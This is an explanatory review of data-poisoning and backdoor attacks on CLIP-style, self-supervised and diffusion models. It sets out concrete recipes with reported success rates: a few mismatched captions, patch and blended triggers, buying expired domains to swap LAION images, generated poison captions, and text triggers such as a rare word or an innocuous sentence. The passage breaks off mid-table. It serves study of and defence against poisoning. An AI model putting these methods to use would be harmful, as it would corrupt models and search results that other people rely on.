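# Data Poisoning of Contrastive, Self-Supervised and Text-to-Image Models

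## What are these models, and what does it mean to poison them?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data before training starts, so that the trained model behaves in a way its developers did not intend. Each added or altered example is a poison sample, and the poisoning rate is the fraction of the training set made up of poison samples. Early attacks targeted classifiers trained on small, carefully labelled datasets. Models that learn from pictures scraped from the web are more attractive targets because their training sets contain hundreds of millions or even billions of images.

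Three families of image model depend on data like this. CLIP-style models learn to match pictures with captions, self-supervised models learn from pictures alone, and text-to-image generators learn to draw what a caption describes. CLIP-style and self-supervised training both produce encoders, which are networks that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other software uses these embeddings.

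### Matching pictures with captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Both produce embeddings with the same number of entries, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence. The comparison is usually made with cosine similarity, which scales both embeddings to length one, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. A result of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means that they are largely unrelated.

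Training proceeds in batches of N pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case). Any image in the batch could go with any caption, which makes N² combinations, and only N of them occurred in the data. Training raises the similarity of those N pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N. Pulling matching items together while pushing the rest apart is what "contrastive learning" means. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, write out the quantity that training minimises:

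$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_j^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_k^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}$$

The vectors $z_j^I$ and $z_k^T$ are the embeddings of the j-th image and the k-th caption, both scaled to length one. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which for such vectors is the cosine similarity. The temperature τ is a positive number learned during training, and a small τ magnifies differences in similarity. Each fraction in the left-hand sum is the probability that the model gives to an image's own caption among all the captions in the batch, and each fraction in the right-hand sum is the probability it gives to a caption's own image among all the images. The loss falls as these probabilities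 approach 1.

Suppose that an image has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with every other, and that τ is 0.07, CLIP's starting value. In a batch of two pairs, the correct caption gets a probability of about 95%. In a batch of 32,768, it gets about 0.05%, because the small contributions of thousands of other captions add up. Training with large batches therefore keeps pulling an image strongly towards its own caption after the pull from a small batch would have become weak.

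The formula includes no check that caption j describes image j. The only supervision is that the two were paired in the dataset, so whoever adds a pair also sets its training target. This is how, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), three mismatched pairs among three million could change how a CLIP-style model classified one chosen image.

### From an encoder to an answer

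An encoder by itself only produces numbers. People usually get a classification out of it in one of two ways.

Zero-shot classification needs no further training. The user writes a description for each class, typically from a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and encodes it with the text encoder. The model predicts the class whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding. For ImageNet, a standard dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues averaged each class's text embeddings over 80 such templates. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all of them.

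A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen image encoder's embeddings of labelled images, often only a few. It doesn't use a text encoder, so it also works for image encoders trained without captions.

Zero-shot classification depends on both encoders and on the wording of the class descriptions, while a linear probe depends on the image encoder and on labelled data that an attacker normally never touches. An attack can succeed under one test and fail under the other, so an attack success rate (the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted) is hard to interpret unless the test is named. Studies also measure success differently. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and reported the fraction that put the chosen picture in the chosen class, while others count how many pictures a single model misclassifies.

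### Learning from pictures alone

Most self-supervised methods for images start from two edited copies of the same photograph. Each edit is called an augmentation, and each edited copy is a view. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which uses a random crop, a random colour distortion and a blur. The two views of one photograph form a matching pair, and the loss pushes them away from the views of all other photographs in the batch. This loss has the same form as CLIP's, with the second view in place of the caption. During training, a small extra network called the projection head sits between the encoder and the loss. The developer discards it after training and keeps the encoder.

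Chen and colleagues found that crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and that colour histograms alone can distinguish photographs. A network may therefore match two views of a photograph by colour and learn little about what they show. Distorting the colours prevents this. The finding suggests that two-view training favours whatever feature the views most easily share, and an attacker can try to supply such a feature.

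MoCo (Momentum Contrast) uses the same principle but takes its non-matching examples from a long queue of embeddings from recent batches, so the number of comparisons does not depend on the batch size. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. A second encoder computes the stored embeddings. It is not trained directly. After each step, its weights become 0.999 times their old value plus 0.001 times the first encoder's weights. Because the second encoder changes slowly, old and new entries in the queue remain comparable. He, Fan and colleagues trained one version on about 940 million public Instagram images.

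*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which uses no non-matching examples. An "online" network receives one view of an image and learns to predict the embedding that a "target" network gives to the other view. The target network slowly follows the online one, as in MoCo. A network that output the same vector for every image would predict perfectly but learn nothing, a failure known as collapse. This did not happen in the experiments, and Grill, Strub and colleagues hypothesized that the combination of an extra prediction layer on the online side and the slowly changing target prevented it.

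Masked-image reconstruction trains a model to fill in hidden parts of a single image, with no second view to compare. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into patches, hid a random 75% of them, trained an encoder and a small decoder to reconstruct the missing pixels, and then discarded the decoder. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. The method depends much less on augmentation. After fine-tuning (further training of the whole encoder on labelled data), accuracy on ImageNet was 84.0% with no augmentation and 84.9% with random crops. Poison that relies on what two views have in common would need another way to affect such a model.

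### Drawing from a caption

The text-to-image generators discussed here are mostly latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed this design to reduce the computation needed when working on raw pixels. Training has two stages. In the first, an autoencoder learns to compress an image x into a much smaller grid of numbers z, called the latent, and to turn z back into an image with little visible loss. Developers can train the autoencoder once and reuse it.

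The second stage uses image-caption pairs. For a pair (x, y), the training program compresses x to z, picks a random step t, and mixes in random noise ε in an amount that depends on t, which gives a noisy latent $z_t$. A network then receives $z_t$, the step t and the caption, and has to predict the noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

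Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise-predicting network with weights θ, c(y) is the sequence of vectors that a text encoder produces from the caption y, and 𝔼 is the average over images, captions, noise and steps. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, predicts the noise using the user's prompt in place of the caption, removes it bit by bit, and decodes the final latent into an image.

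The text enters through a mechanism called cross-attention, which sits at several layers of the network:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries Q come from the image, one vector for each location in the latent. The keys K and values V come from the text, one of each per word or word fragment, and d is the length of a key. At each location, the network multiplies the query with every key to get scores, which the softmax turns into weights that add up to 1. The network then uses the weighted mixture of the values in its computation for that location. The word "dog" in a prompt shapes the picture through those keys and values, and the network learned how to form and use them from images whose captions included "dog". If the word is paired with pictures of something else often enough, its meaning in the generator should shift. Nightshade,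 a poisoning attack on image generators, exploits concept sparsity, the fact that any one concept accounts for only a tiny share of the training data.

Later generators extend this basic design. Stability AI's SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) has a noise-predicting network three times larger than those in earlier Stable Diffusion models, and a second text encoder that gives cross-attention more text information.

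### What an attacker wants, and what an attacker can do

In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one input and tries to make the model give a specific wrong output for it. The attacker might want a CLIP-style model to mislabel a particular photograph as "basketball". The attacker also wants the model to behave normally on other inputs, since widespread failures could lead someone to inspect it.

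A backdoor changes a model's output on any input that contains a trigger. Carlini and Terzis used a small checkerboard patch as the trigger. The model should give the attacker's label to any image with the patch and appear normal on other images. In a text-to-image model, the trigger can be a phrase in the prompt.

Availability poisoning, also called indiscriminate poisoning, aims to make a model perform poorly in general rather than produce a chosen output. Researchers measure its success by the drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs. Someone might use it to spoil unauthorised training on their own pictures.

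Poison samples also differ in how visible they are. A dirty-label sample has a caption or label that plainly does not fit the image, while a clean-label sample has one that looks right. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) instead defines dirty-label attacks as those that change both content and label, and clean-label attacks as those that change only the content. That definition is less useful because swapping the image behind an existing caption for an unrelated one would count as a clean-label attack, even though anyone could see that the picture and caption do not belong together.

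The attacker's powers matter at least as much as the aims. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who may leave poisoned data online for a victim to download, or train a poisoned model and share its weights. Someone who only adds data can't control the other examples, the number of training steps or the augmentations, and the poison has to work in spite of them. Someone who releases a model, or tampers with the training code, can keep adjusting until the backdoor works and then publish. A poisoning rate is of little use in describing this second attacker, who may control all the data. Reviews often conflate the two. For example, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) groups together adversaries who manipulate "pretraining data or model updates". Model updates are the weight changes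 that participants submit when several parties train a model jointly, and someone who only adds data to a scraped dataset can't submit them.

Papers make different assumptions even about attackers who can only manipulate data. Saha and colleagues assume an attacker who posts images on public websites, hopes that a scraper collects some of them, and needs no knowledge of the model. Yang and colleagues assume one who can add up to 1% of the dataset and knows the architecture and training settings. Carlini and Terzis considered 1% absurd for CLIP because it would mean millions of samples, and studied attacks with far fewer. How well a reported success rate applies to real attacks depends on these assumptions.

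### Why scraped data is exposed

The most obvious reason people don't check this data by hand is its volume. Gupta and Passerone describe how software built LAION-5B, a public dataset behind many CLIP-style models and image generators. It searched web archives for image tags with descriptive text, found 20 to 30 billion candidates, downloaded roughly half, and filtered those down to 5.85 billion image-text pairs. At one second per pair, one person would need about 185 years to look through them. Saha and colleagues note that inspecting unlabelled data takes about as much work as labelling it, which is the work that using unlabelled data was meant to avoid.

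Developers reasonably accepted these errors because neural networks tolerate a lot of random label noise, and noisy web data can even make them more reliable on unfamiliar images. But random errors tend to cancel out, whereas an attacker's errors all push the model in the same direction. Tolerance of random noise is therefore little evidence that a model can withstand poisoning.

Training data is cleaned automatically, but usually for purposes other than removing poison. LAION's filter used an existing CLIP model to drop pairs whose caption fits the picture badly. That may well catch crude dirty-label poison, if the model scores the mismatch as one, but it gives no reason to drop a clean-label sample. The curation behind DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, started from trusted collections such as ImageNet and retrieved similar-looking pictures, keeping 142 million of 1.2 billion candidates.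 A poisoned photograph that still looks like an ImageNet photograph would presumably pass. Retrieval of this sort remains in use, and *DINOv3* (2025) compares it with clustering and with raw data by the quality of the resulting features, not by security. Carlini and Terzis note that an attacker can evade exact-match duplicate removal by adding a little random noise to the image or changing a few words in the caption, without weakening the attack.

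Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a cheap way to get poison into a particular dataset. Publishers of the largest datasets usually distribute a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can serve any image from the old address. For $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000 they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined. This attacker cannot change the captions, and so is more restricted than the attacker in Carlini and Terzis, who chooses both the image and the caption.

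Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. They proposed that publishers include a cryptographic hash of each file so that users can detect swapped images, and six of the ten datasets adopted the check. The check also flags images that were harmlessly resized or re-encoded, because any change to the file changes its hash. It only covers changes made after the publisher compiled the list, so poison that was already online by then gets a valid hash.

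## How can a few image-caption pairs corrupt a CLIP-style model?

The attack that Carlini and Terzis ran in 2021 requires no access to the model and no specially computed images. The attacker chooses a photograph and a wrong label for it, then publishes copies of the photograph with captions that mention the label. To make a CLIP-style model classify one particular dog photo as a basketball, the attacker would pair it with "A photo of a kid playing with a basketball" and a number of similar sentences. If x′ is the chosen photo and Y′ is the set of captions, the poison set is

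$$\mathcal{P} = \{(x', c) : c \in Y'\}$$

and the victim trains on the ordinary data plus $\mathcal{P}$. A longer list of captions gives more poison samples.

They collected captions in two ways. One was to search the training data for every caption containing the label word. Most of these fit, and the attack still works even though some don't, such as a caption that contains "basketball" but describes a hoop with no net on the side of a house. The other was to put the label into the 80 templates behind CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which gives captions such as "a toy basketball". This assumes that the attacker can guess the sentences that people will later compare the photo with.

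### Why the captions have to vary

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of labels, so if someone mislabels an image, the network can only fit the error by moving the image towards the wrong label. CLIP has two encoders, so training can fit a mismatched pair by moving either the photo's embedding towards the caption's or the caption's towards the photo's. Carlini and Terzis wanted to corrupt the image encoder, so only a change to the photo's embedding helped them.

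Consider a batch of three pairs:

- the target photo of a dog, with the poisoned caption "a kid playing with a basketball"
- a real basketball photo, with the caption "a player attempts a basketball dunk"
- another dog photo, with the caption "a dog on the grass"

Suppose the model has already learned both subjects and maps everything about dogs to the embedding (1, 0) and everything about basketball to (0, 1). Similarities are 1 within a subject and 0 across subjects. With a temperature of 0.5, chosen to keep the numbers readable, the model assigns the target photo's own caption a probability of 1/(1 + 1 + e²), or about 11%. The contrastive loss for the whole batch is 1.08. The table gives the loss after each possible change.

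| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.08 |
| The target photo moves to (0, 1) | 0.59 |
| Only the poisoned caption moves to (1, 0) | 0.59 |
| Both basketball captions move to (1, 0) | 1.26 |

Moving the photo and moving its caption reduce the loss equally. With a single poisoned caption, the text encoder could therefore memorise one odd sentence as being about dogs, without the photo moving. If the photo comes with many different captions, the text encoder has to move each of them separately or move the word they share, "basketball". In the last row, where the word moves, the real basketball photo no longer matches its own caption and the loss ends up higher than it was at the start. Moving the photo matches it to all the poisoned captions at once and leaves the real basketball pairs unchanged.

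Real training makes many small adjustments to both encoders, so the outcome can be a mixture. Carlini and Terzis's argument is a plausible explanation of why the attack works, but they give it only in words and did not test it directly. None of their ablations (experiments that change one part of the set-up at a time) compares a varied caption set with one repeated caption.

### Three pairs in three million

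Carlini and Terzis ran their main experiments on two datasets of captioned images from the internet: Conceptual Captions, with 3 million pairs, and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. For each attack, they chose a random target photo from the Conceptual Captions validation set and a random wrong class from ImageNet's 1,000, then made between 1 and 512 poison samples. They trained each CLIP model from scratch with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Because different photos can be poisoned independently, they could test several attacks on one model and needed only 32 models for the whole experiment. Training each model took about 100 GPU-hours on Conceptual Captions and about 600 on YFCC.

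Poisoning three of the 3 million image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions caused about 40% of models to assign the target photo to the attacker's chosen class in zero-shot classification, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images. An earlier attack by Carlini on semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled and many unlabelled images, required poisoning 0.1% of the data, a thousand times the rate used here.

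Training ran for 30 passes over the data in batches of 1,024 pairs, or about 88,000 steps, and at most 90 of those steps included one of the three poison samples. So few exposures could be enough because the model only had to memorise something about a single picture, and the test used that same picture. CLIP-style models also have a wider gap between training and test performance than supervised classifiers do, which suggests that they memorise more. The target photos came from a validation set, so the training data presumably contained no correctly captioned copies to counteract the poison. An attacker who wanted to relabel a famous photograph would have to overcome many such copies, and the experiments didn't include that case.

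On YFCC, an attack with 15 poison samples among 15 million pairs succeeded about 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis concluded that the larger dataset "isn't much harder" to poison. But the three-sample attack, at the same poisoning rate, succeeded about 40% of the time, twice as often with a fifth as many poison samples. With 32 models per attack, the difference is about 13 successes versus 6, a little under two standard errors, so these two results don't show whether more clean data protects a model.

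### From one photo to any photo with a patch

A backdoor needs a small change to the recipe. The attacker uses a different image for each poison sample and adds the same trigger to all of them:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{(x_i \oplus bd,\, c) : c \in Y',\ x_i \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{subset}}\}$$

Here $x_i \oplus bd$ is the i-th image with the trigger *bd* overlaid, and $\mathcal{X}_{\text{subset}}$ is a small set of ordinary images. The trigger was a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard on a 224 × 224 image, about half a percent of its area. The images had no subject in common, so only the patch consistently appeared with captions about the target label. For this attack, Carlini and Terzis took all captions from the training data rather than using the zero-shot templates.

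A backdoor attack requires the model to learn more than targeted poisoning does. It succeeds only if the image encoder learns the patch as a feature in its own right. The model could instead fit 300 poison samples by memorising each image, but the backdoor would then fail on new images.

With 300 poison samples in Conceptual Captions, a rate of 0.01%, the backdoor attack reached about 50% success against zero-shot classification. Other runs used 150 and 1,500 samples. The paper gives the lowest rate as 0.0005%, but 150 in 3 million is 0.005%. Each model could hold only one backdoor in this design, so every setting needed its own 32 models, and the experiment used almost 10,000 GPU-hours. In some models the backdoor worked on the zero-shot classifier but failed on a linear probe, which did not happen with targeted poisoning.

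### Measuring a backdoor with fewer models

To run ablations at a reasonable cost, Carlini and Terzis needed a measure that varied less from one model to the next. They called it the backdoor z-score. It compares how similar the embeddings of two random images are when both carry the patch and when neither does. In print, the definition is:

$$\frac{\text{Mean}\,\langle f(u\oplus bd), f(v\oplus bd)\rangle - \text{Mean}\,\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle}{\text{Var}\,\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle}$$

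where f is the image encoder and u and v are random images. In a model with 0.01% poison, two unmodified images had a typical similarity of about 0.1, and two images with the patch had a similarity of 0.78. Carlini and Terzis describe this as a gap of five standard deviations.

The printed formula divides by the variance, but the description counts standard deviations. If 0.68 is five standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 0.136 and the variance is about 0.0185. Dividing 0.68 by that variance would give a score of about 37, while the reported scores are all below 6. For the formula to give a score of 5, the variance would have to be 0.136 and the standard deviation about 0.37, so a similarity of 0.78 would be less than two standard deviations above normal. The denominator should almost certainly be the standard deviation, as in an ordinary z-score.

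Similarity can't exceed 1, so the highest possible score for this model is about 0.9/0.136, or 6.6. Scores between 5 and 6 are close to that limit, so the measure can't distinguish a strong backdoor from a slightly stronger one.

A more basic limitation is that a high z-score doesn't show that images with the patch get the label the attacker wanted. Carlini and Terzis justify the measure by showing that the probability of two natural images having the same label rises exponentially with their similarity. A high z-score therefore means that images with the patch probably all get the same label, so the paper's claim that it "directly measures attack success rate" is a bit too strong.

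### Patch placement, patch size and model size

Each point in the ablations comes from eight trained models. The better way to place the patch depended on the number of poison samples. With 75 samples, a patch always in the upper left gave a z-score of 2.5, while randomly placed patches gave a score near zero. Above about 300 samples, random placement worked better, because extra samples made it much more effective but barely strengthened the fixed-position attack. Random placement then worked wherever the patch appeared in a test image. The reversal surprised Carlini and Terzis, who had expected a fixed position to work better because a model should find it easier to learn a pattern that always appears in the same corner.

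With 75 poison samples, a 2 × 2 patch did not work, a 4 × 4 patch began to work, and the attack became more effective as the patch size increased to 16 × 16. Larger patches gave no significant gain, and a 32 × 32 patch may have been slightly worse.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor. At 5 million parameters the outcome depended on the training run, with a z-score of 5.4 in one model and 0.3 in another. At 30 million, every model had a z-score between 5.1 and 5.9. Carlini and Terzis only shrank their standard model, since larger ones were too expensive to train, so these results don't cover models bigger than the standard one.

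### What later experiments confirmed and changed

The 50% figure from 2021 now looks low. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50 CLIP models on Conceptual Captions with "banana" as the target label. They added the patch to ImageNet validation images from other classes and measured the share that the zero-shot classifier called a banana. That share was 95.3% with 75 poison samples, 98.1% with 300 and 99.9% with 1,500. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) got 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs left after many of the dataset's links had expired.

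None of these experiments isolates the reason for the increase. Bansal and colleagues trained for 64 passes instead of 30 and used batches of 128 instead of 1,024, but Huang and colleagues kept 30 passes and batches of 1,024 and still reached 100%. Both groups used a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) from the 2021 study. Both also wrote their poisoned captions from templates, such as "a photo of a banana", while Carlini and Terzis took captions from the dataset. The captions are a likely cause, because a zero-shot classifier compares each image with sentences like these, so the poisoned pairs train the model on the kind of sentence used to classify images. With such captions, it also matters less which of the two encoders changes, because the patched images and the sentence end up close together either way and the classifier gives the attacker's answer.

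The finding about placement did not generalize either. Bansal and colleagues put their patch at random positions and reached 95.3% with 75 samples, a setting in which Carlini and Terzis had found almost no effect. Bansal and colleagues used a random-noise patch instead of a checkerboard, and their training differed in the ways described above, so the threshold of 300 samples is probably specific to the 2021 set-up.

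Bansal and colleagues also measured how the trigger changes the embeddings. In a clean model, the average distance between an image and its copy with the trigger was 0.4 (a cosine similarity of 0.8). In a poisoned model it was 1.62 (a similarity of 0.19), so the trigger had largely overridden the content of the picture. Photographs of real bananas stayed with the other clean photographs, at a distance of 1.5 from the images with triggers. The backdoor had tied the trigger to the word "banana" without making images with the trigger resemble pictures of bananas.

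Later work did not repeat the 2021 targeted poisoning result in the same form. Huang and colleagues report 100% success, but they poisoned 0.01% of the data, which is about 230 copies of one image. They describe choosing a single target image at random, so 100% appears to mean that one attempt worked. Their result is consistent with the 2021 finding but doesn't test whether three samples are enough.

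A visible patch with a false caption is easy for a person to spot, and both groups tried less obvious attacks. A blended trigger mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture. Bansal and colleagues made each pixel 80% original and 20% noise, and Huang and colleagues used a transparent Hello Kitty image. WaNet, developed for supervised classifiers, bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. A label-consistent attack uses a visible patch but adds it only to images whose captions already mention the target. It leaves the captions unchanged, which makes it a clean-label attack.

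| Trigger | Bansal and colleagues, ResNet-50, 0.05% poison | Huang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Huang and colleagues, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false caption | 99.9% | 100% (0.01% poison) | 99.8% (0.1%) |
| Blended pattern, false caption | 99.5% | 75.9% (0.1%) | 95.8% (0.1%) |
| WaNet warping, false caption | 99.2% | 83.8% (0.1%) | 12.2% (0.1%) |
| Patch, original caption | 83.6% | 95.0% (0.07%) | 19.0% (0.07%) |

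ViT-B/16, in the last column, is a vision transformer, an image encoder that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. In several cases, changing the encoder made more difference than changing the trigger. The label-consistent attack was nearly perfect on a ResNet-50 but mostly failed on the transformer, as did warping, while blending worked better on the transformer. Even the plain patch was used at ten times the poisoning rate on the transformer, and Huang and colleagues chose their rates with a rough search for the lowest one that worked. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can't count on the higher success rates.

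The label-consistent attack also depends on how common the target is. The 0.07% poisoning rate in Huang and colleagues' experiment amounts to about 1,600 pictures whose captions already mention bananas, and they chose "banana" partly because it appears often in Conceptual Captions. An attacker who targeted a rare object would have far fewer genuine pictures and would have to publish more pictures.

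Huang and colleagues also put several backdoors in one model. With three triggers, each leading to a different label, the attack on a ResNet-50 had a 74.7% success rate. Two or three unrelated attackers could apparently poison the same dataset without cancelling each other out.

The models these groups trained from scratch are all weak by current standards. Their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was mostly between 15% and 19%, while OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP reaches 59.6%. To test whether a strong model could acquire a backdoor, Bansal and colleagues trained OpenAI's model further on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 carried the patch. The attack succeeded on 94.6% of images, and ordinary accuracy fell only to 58.4%. The experiment resembles an attack in which someone downloads a popular model, alters it and uploads it again. It is weaker evidence about poison in the original 400 million pairs, because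 the poisoning rate in the extra training was high, at 0.3%.

Conceptual Captions also seems to contain a backdoor that nobody planted, apparently created by repetition. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption, about 0.03% of their data. They used optimisation to search for a cake-like pattern that would make a model associate any image with that caption. When they added the pattern to ImageNet pictures, it worked on 92.4% of them in their own model and on 98.9% in a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger dataset of 12 million pairs. Such a search can sometimes find a pattern that fools a model with no backdoor, but the same procedure did not produce a strong trigger for an ordinary ImageNet class, which supports their view that the cake pattern exploits a backdoor.

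### Redirecting a whole class

An attacker might also want searches for one subject to return pictures of another, without needing a trigger in the search. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He et al., 2022) studied this in text-to-image search, where the system returns the pictures whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's typed description.

The poison samples pair captions about one class with images from a different class, for example sheep captions with aeroplane photos. The test uses captions and aeroplane photos that the model did not see in training, so memorising particular pairs is not enough for the attack to succeed. The measure of success is Hit@K, the share of searches in which a target image appears among the first K results.

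They fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP, with a transformer image encoder, for 10 passes over the data. The attack was much better at getting wrong pictures into the top results than into first place. In a dataset that combined Flickr30k and PASCAL, 125 poisoned pairs (0.08%) put an aeroplane among the first five results in 86% of sheep searches, compared with 9% for the unpoisoned baseline, but an aeroplane came first in only 28%. On COCO, a larger dataset, they used 1,420 poisoned pairs (0.24%) to steer boat searches towards dogs. A dog appeared in the top ten in 52% of searches, up from 12%, but came first slightly less often than before.

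A simpler version makes every sheep caption retrieve one particular aeroplane photo, which appeared in the top five results in 93% of searches. Yang and colleagues also redirected two classes at once, such as boats to dogs and zebras to trains, and both redirections worked. The largest reported drops in retrieval on normal queries were under three percentage points compared with the clean model.

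These poisoning rates are higher than 0.0001%, but the fine-tuning datasets are small, so 0.08% is only 125 pairs. However, the attacker has to get those pairs into a particular fine-tuning set, and a developer is likely to choose that set more carefully than a scrape of the whole web.

### Poisoning through words

All these attacks need a caption, and the simplest method is to copy one from a real picture of the target class. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, argue that copied captions often contain details that weaken the attack. For example, a caption found by searching for "hare" might mostly describe a background that has little to do with hares. Captions are also scarce for many classes. In a collection of 1 million image-caption pairs, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 captions.

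ToxicTextCLIP addresses these two problems by repeating two steps. The first step selects captions that mention the target class and tries removing every combination of up to a few words from each. It treats as background the remaining text that fits the original picture well but has little in common with the class name. It then ranks the captions by how close their backgrounds are to the class in CLIP's embedding space, favoring those whose surroundings also suggest the target. The second step writes new captions from the best ones. A decoder, a text-generating network, receives the caption's embedding mixed with some of the picture's embedding and produces several variants. The program keeps the variants that share the fewest words with one another, which preserves the variety that the attack needs according to Carlini and Terzis's argument. The attacker scores captions with a public CLIP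 model and does not need to know the victim's architecture.

Yao and colleagues chose 24 target photos, gave each a random wrong class and 35 poisoned captions, and trained a ResNet-50 CLIP on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. Their attack succeeded on 23 of the 24 photos (95.8%), compared with 15 (62.5%) for the caption-copying method of Yang and colleagues. On 1 million pairs from YFCC, the figures were 22 and 16. The improvement is probably real, although 24 photos is a small sample. It is too small to show which of the attack's two steps matters more, since removing one reduced the number of successes by two and removing the other reduced it by three. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about which step had which effect.

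The weaker method had 62.5% success with 35 captions per photo, in a dataset a third the size of the one in which Carlini and Terzis had 40% success with three. Yao and colleagues trained for 10 passes instead of 30, with smaller batches, and the shorter training may be much of the reason their success rate was not higher. Carlini and Terzis's 2021 result depends on how long the model trains and on other settings that the attacker does not choose.

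Better captions still change how the model encodes a photo, but an attacker can also put the trigger in the text. Carlini and Terzis reported confirming attacks on the text encoder but gave no numbers. Yao and colleagues paired pictures of boats with captions about other things and added the rare word "zx" to each caption, so that any search containing "zx" would return boats. They used 20 boat pictures with five captions each, or 100 poison samples in a million pairs. On Conceptual Captions, 92.7% of searches with the trigger had a boat as the first result, compared with 0.4% in a clean model. With a whole sentence as the trigger ("Please return high-quality results.") and 50 boat pictures, the figure was 98.7%. On YFCC the figures were lower, at 70.6% and 79.1% respectively.

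Much of this success was possible without the careful captions. When Yao and colleagues added "zx" to randomly chosen captions, 72.1% of searches on Conceptual Captions still returned a boat first. A made-up word is an easy trigger for a model to learn because nothing else in the data gives it a meaning. The trigger sentence is more worrying in practice, since a user could type something like it without suspecting anything, and someone who offers ready-made search prompts could add it to all of them.

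The generated captions are also more fluent than the web captions they replace. Their average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 409, compared with 755 for the originals. A filter for clumsy writing would be more likely to remove the original captions. A person who looked at a pair could still see that the caption does not match the picture.

Yao and colleagues' claim that their attacks preserve ordinary accuracy is roughly true on Conceptual Captions, where targeted poisoning reduced it from 33.4% to 32.2%. On YFCC, accuracy was already low and fell by almost a fifth, from 11.0% to 9.0%.

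## How can a backdoor be learned from images that have no labels?

A backdoor in an encoder trained on unlabelled pictures has to work through the embeddings. The encoder must place any picture with the attacker's patch close to pictures of a chosen category, so that a classifier using the embeddings confuses the two. The attacker can't supply a false label in a caption, as in attacks on CLIP-style models, because the encoder sees only pictures. The attacker can't supply one through the classifier either, because its developer trains it on clean labelled pictures.

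Saha and colleagues planted a backdoor without labels by pasting a patch only onto pictures of the target category. Two-view training favours features that both views share, and the patch is easy to match because it looks almost the same in every view, so the encoder becomes good at detecting it. Since the patch appears only with the target category, the encoder also learns to associate the two, and at test time the patch alone is enough to move a picture's representation towards that category. Attacks such as BadEncoder and BadVision instead alter an encoder's weights directly.

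### Results with a simple patch

Saha and colleagues worked mainly with ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes with about 1,300 training pictures each. They made each patch by enlarging a random 4 × 4 grid of colours to 50 × 50 pixels, then pasted it at random positions on half the pictures of one class. This poisoned about 650 pictures, or 0.5% of the data. After training an encoder, they trained a linear classifier on clean labelled pictures amounting to 1% of the training set.

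They counted false positives, meaning validation pictures from other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class. The validation set has 50 pictures for each of the 99 other classes, so the maximum is 4,950. With Rottweilers as the target, patched pictures produced 458 false positives for a backdoored MoCo v2 (a revised version of MoCo) and 25 for a clean one. For BYOL, the figures were 966 and 32.

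They repeated the experiment with ten target classes and six training methods. The table gives the average number of false positives on patched pictures.

| Method | Training task | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder | Share of the 4,950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
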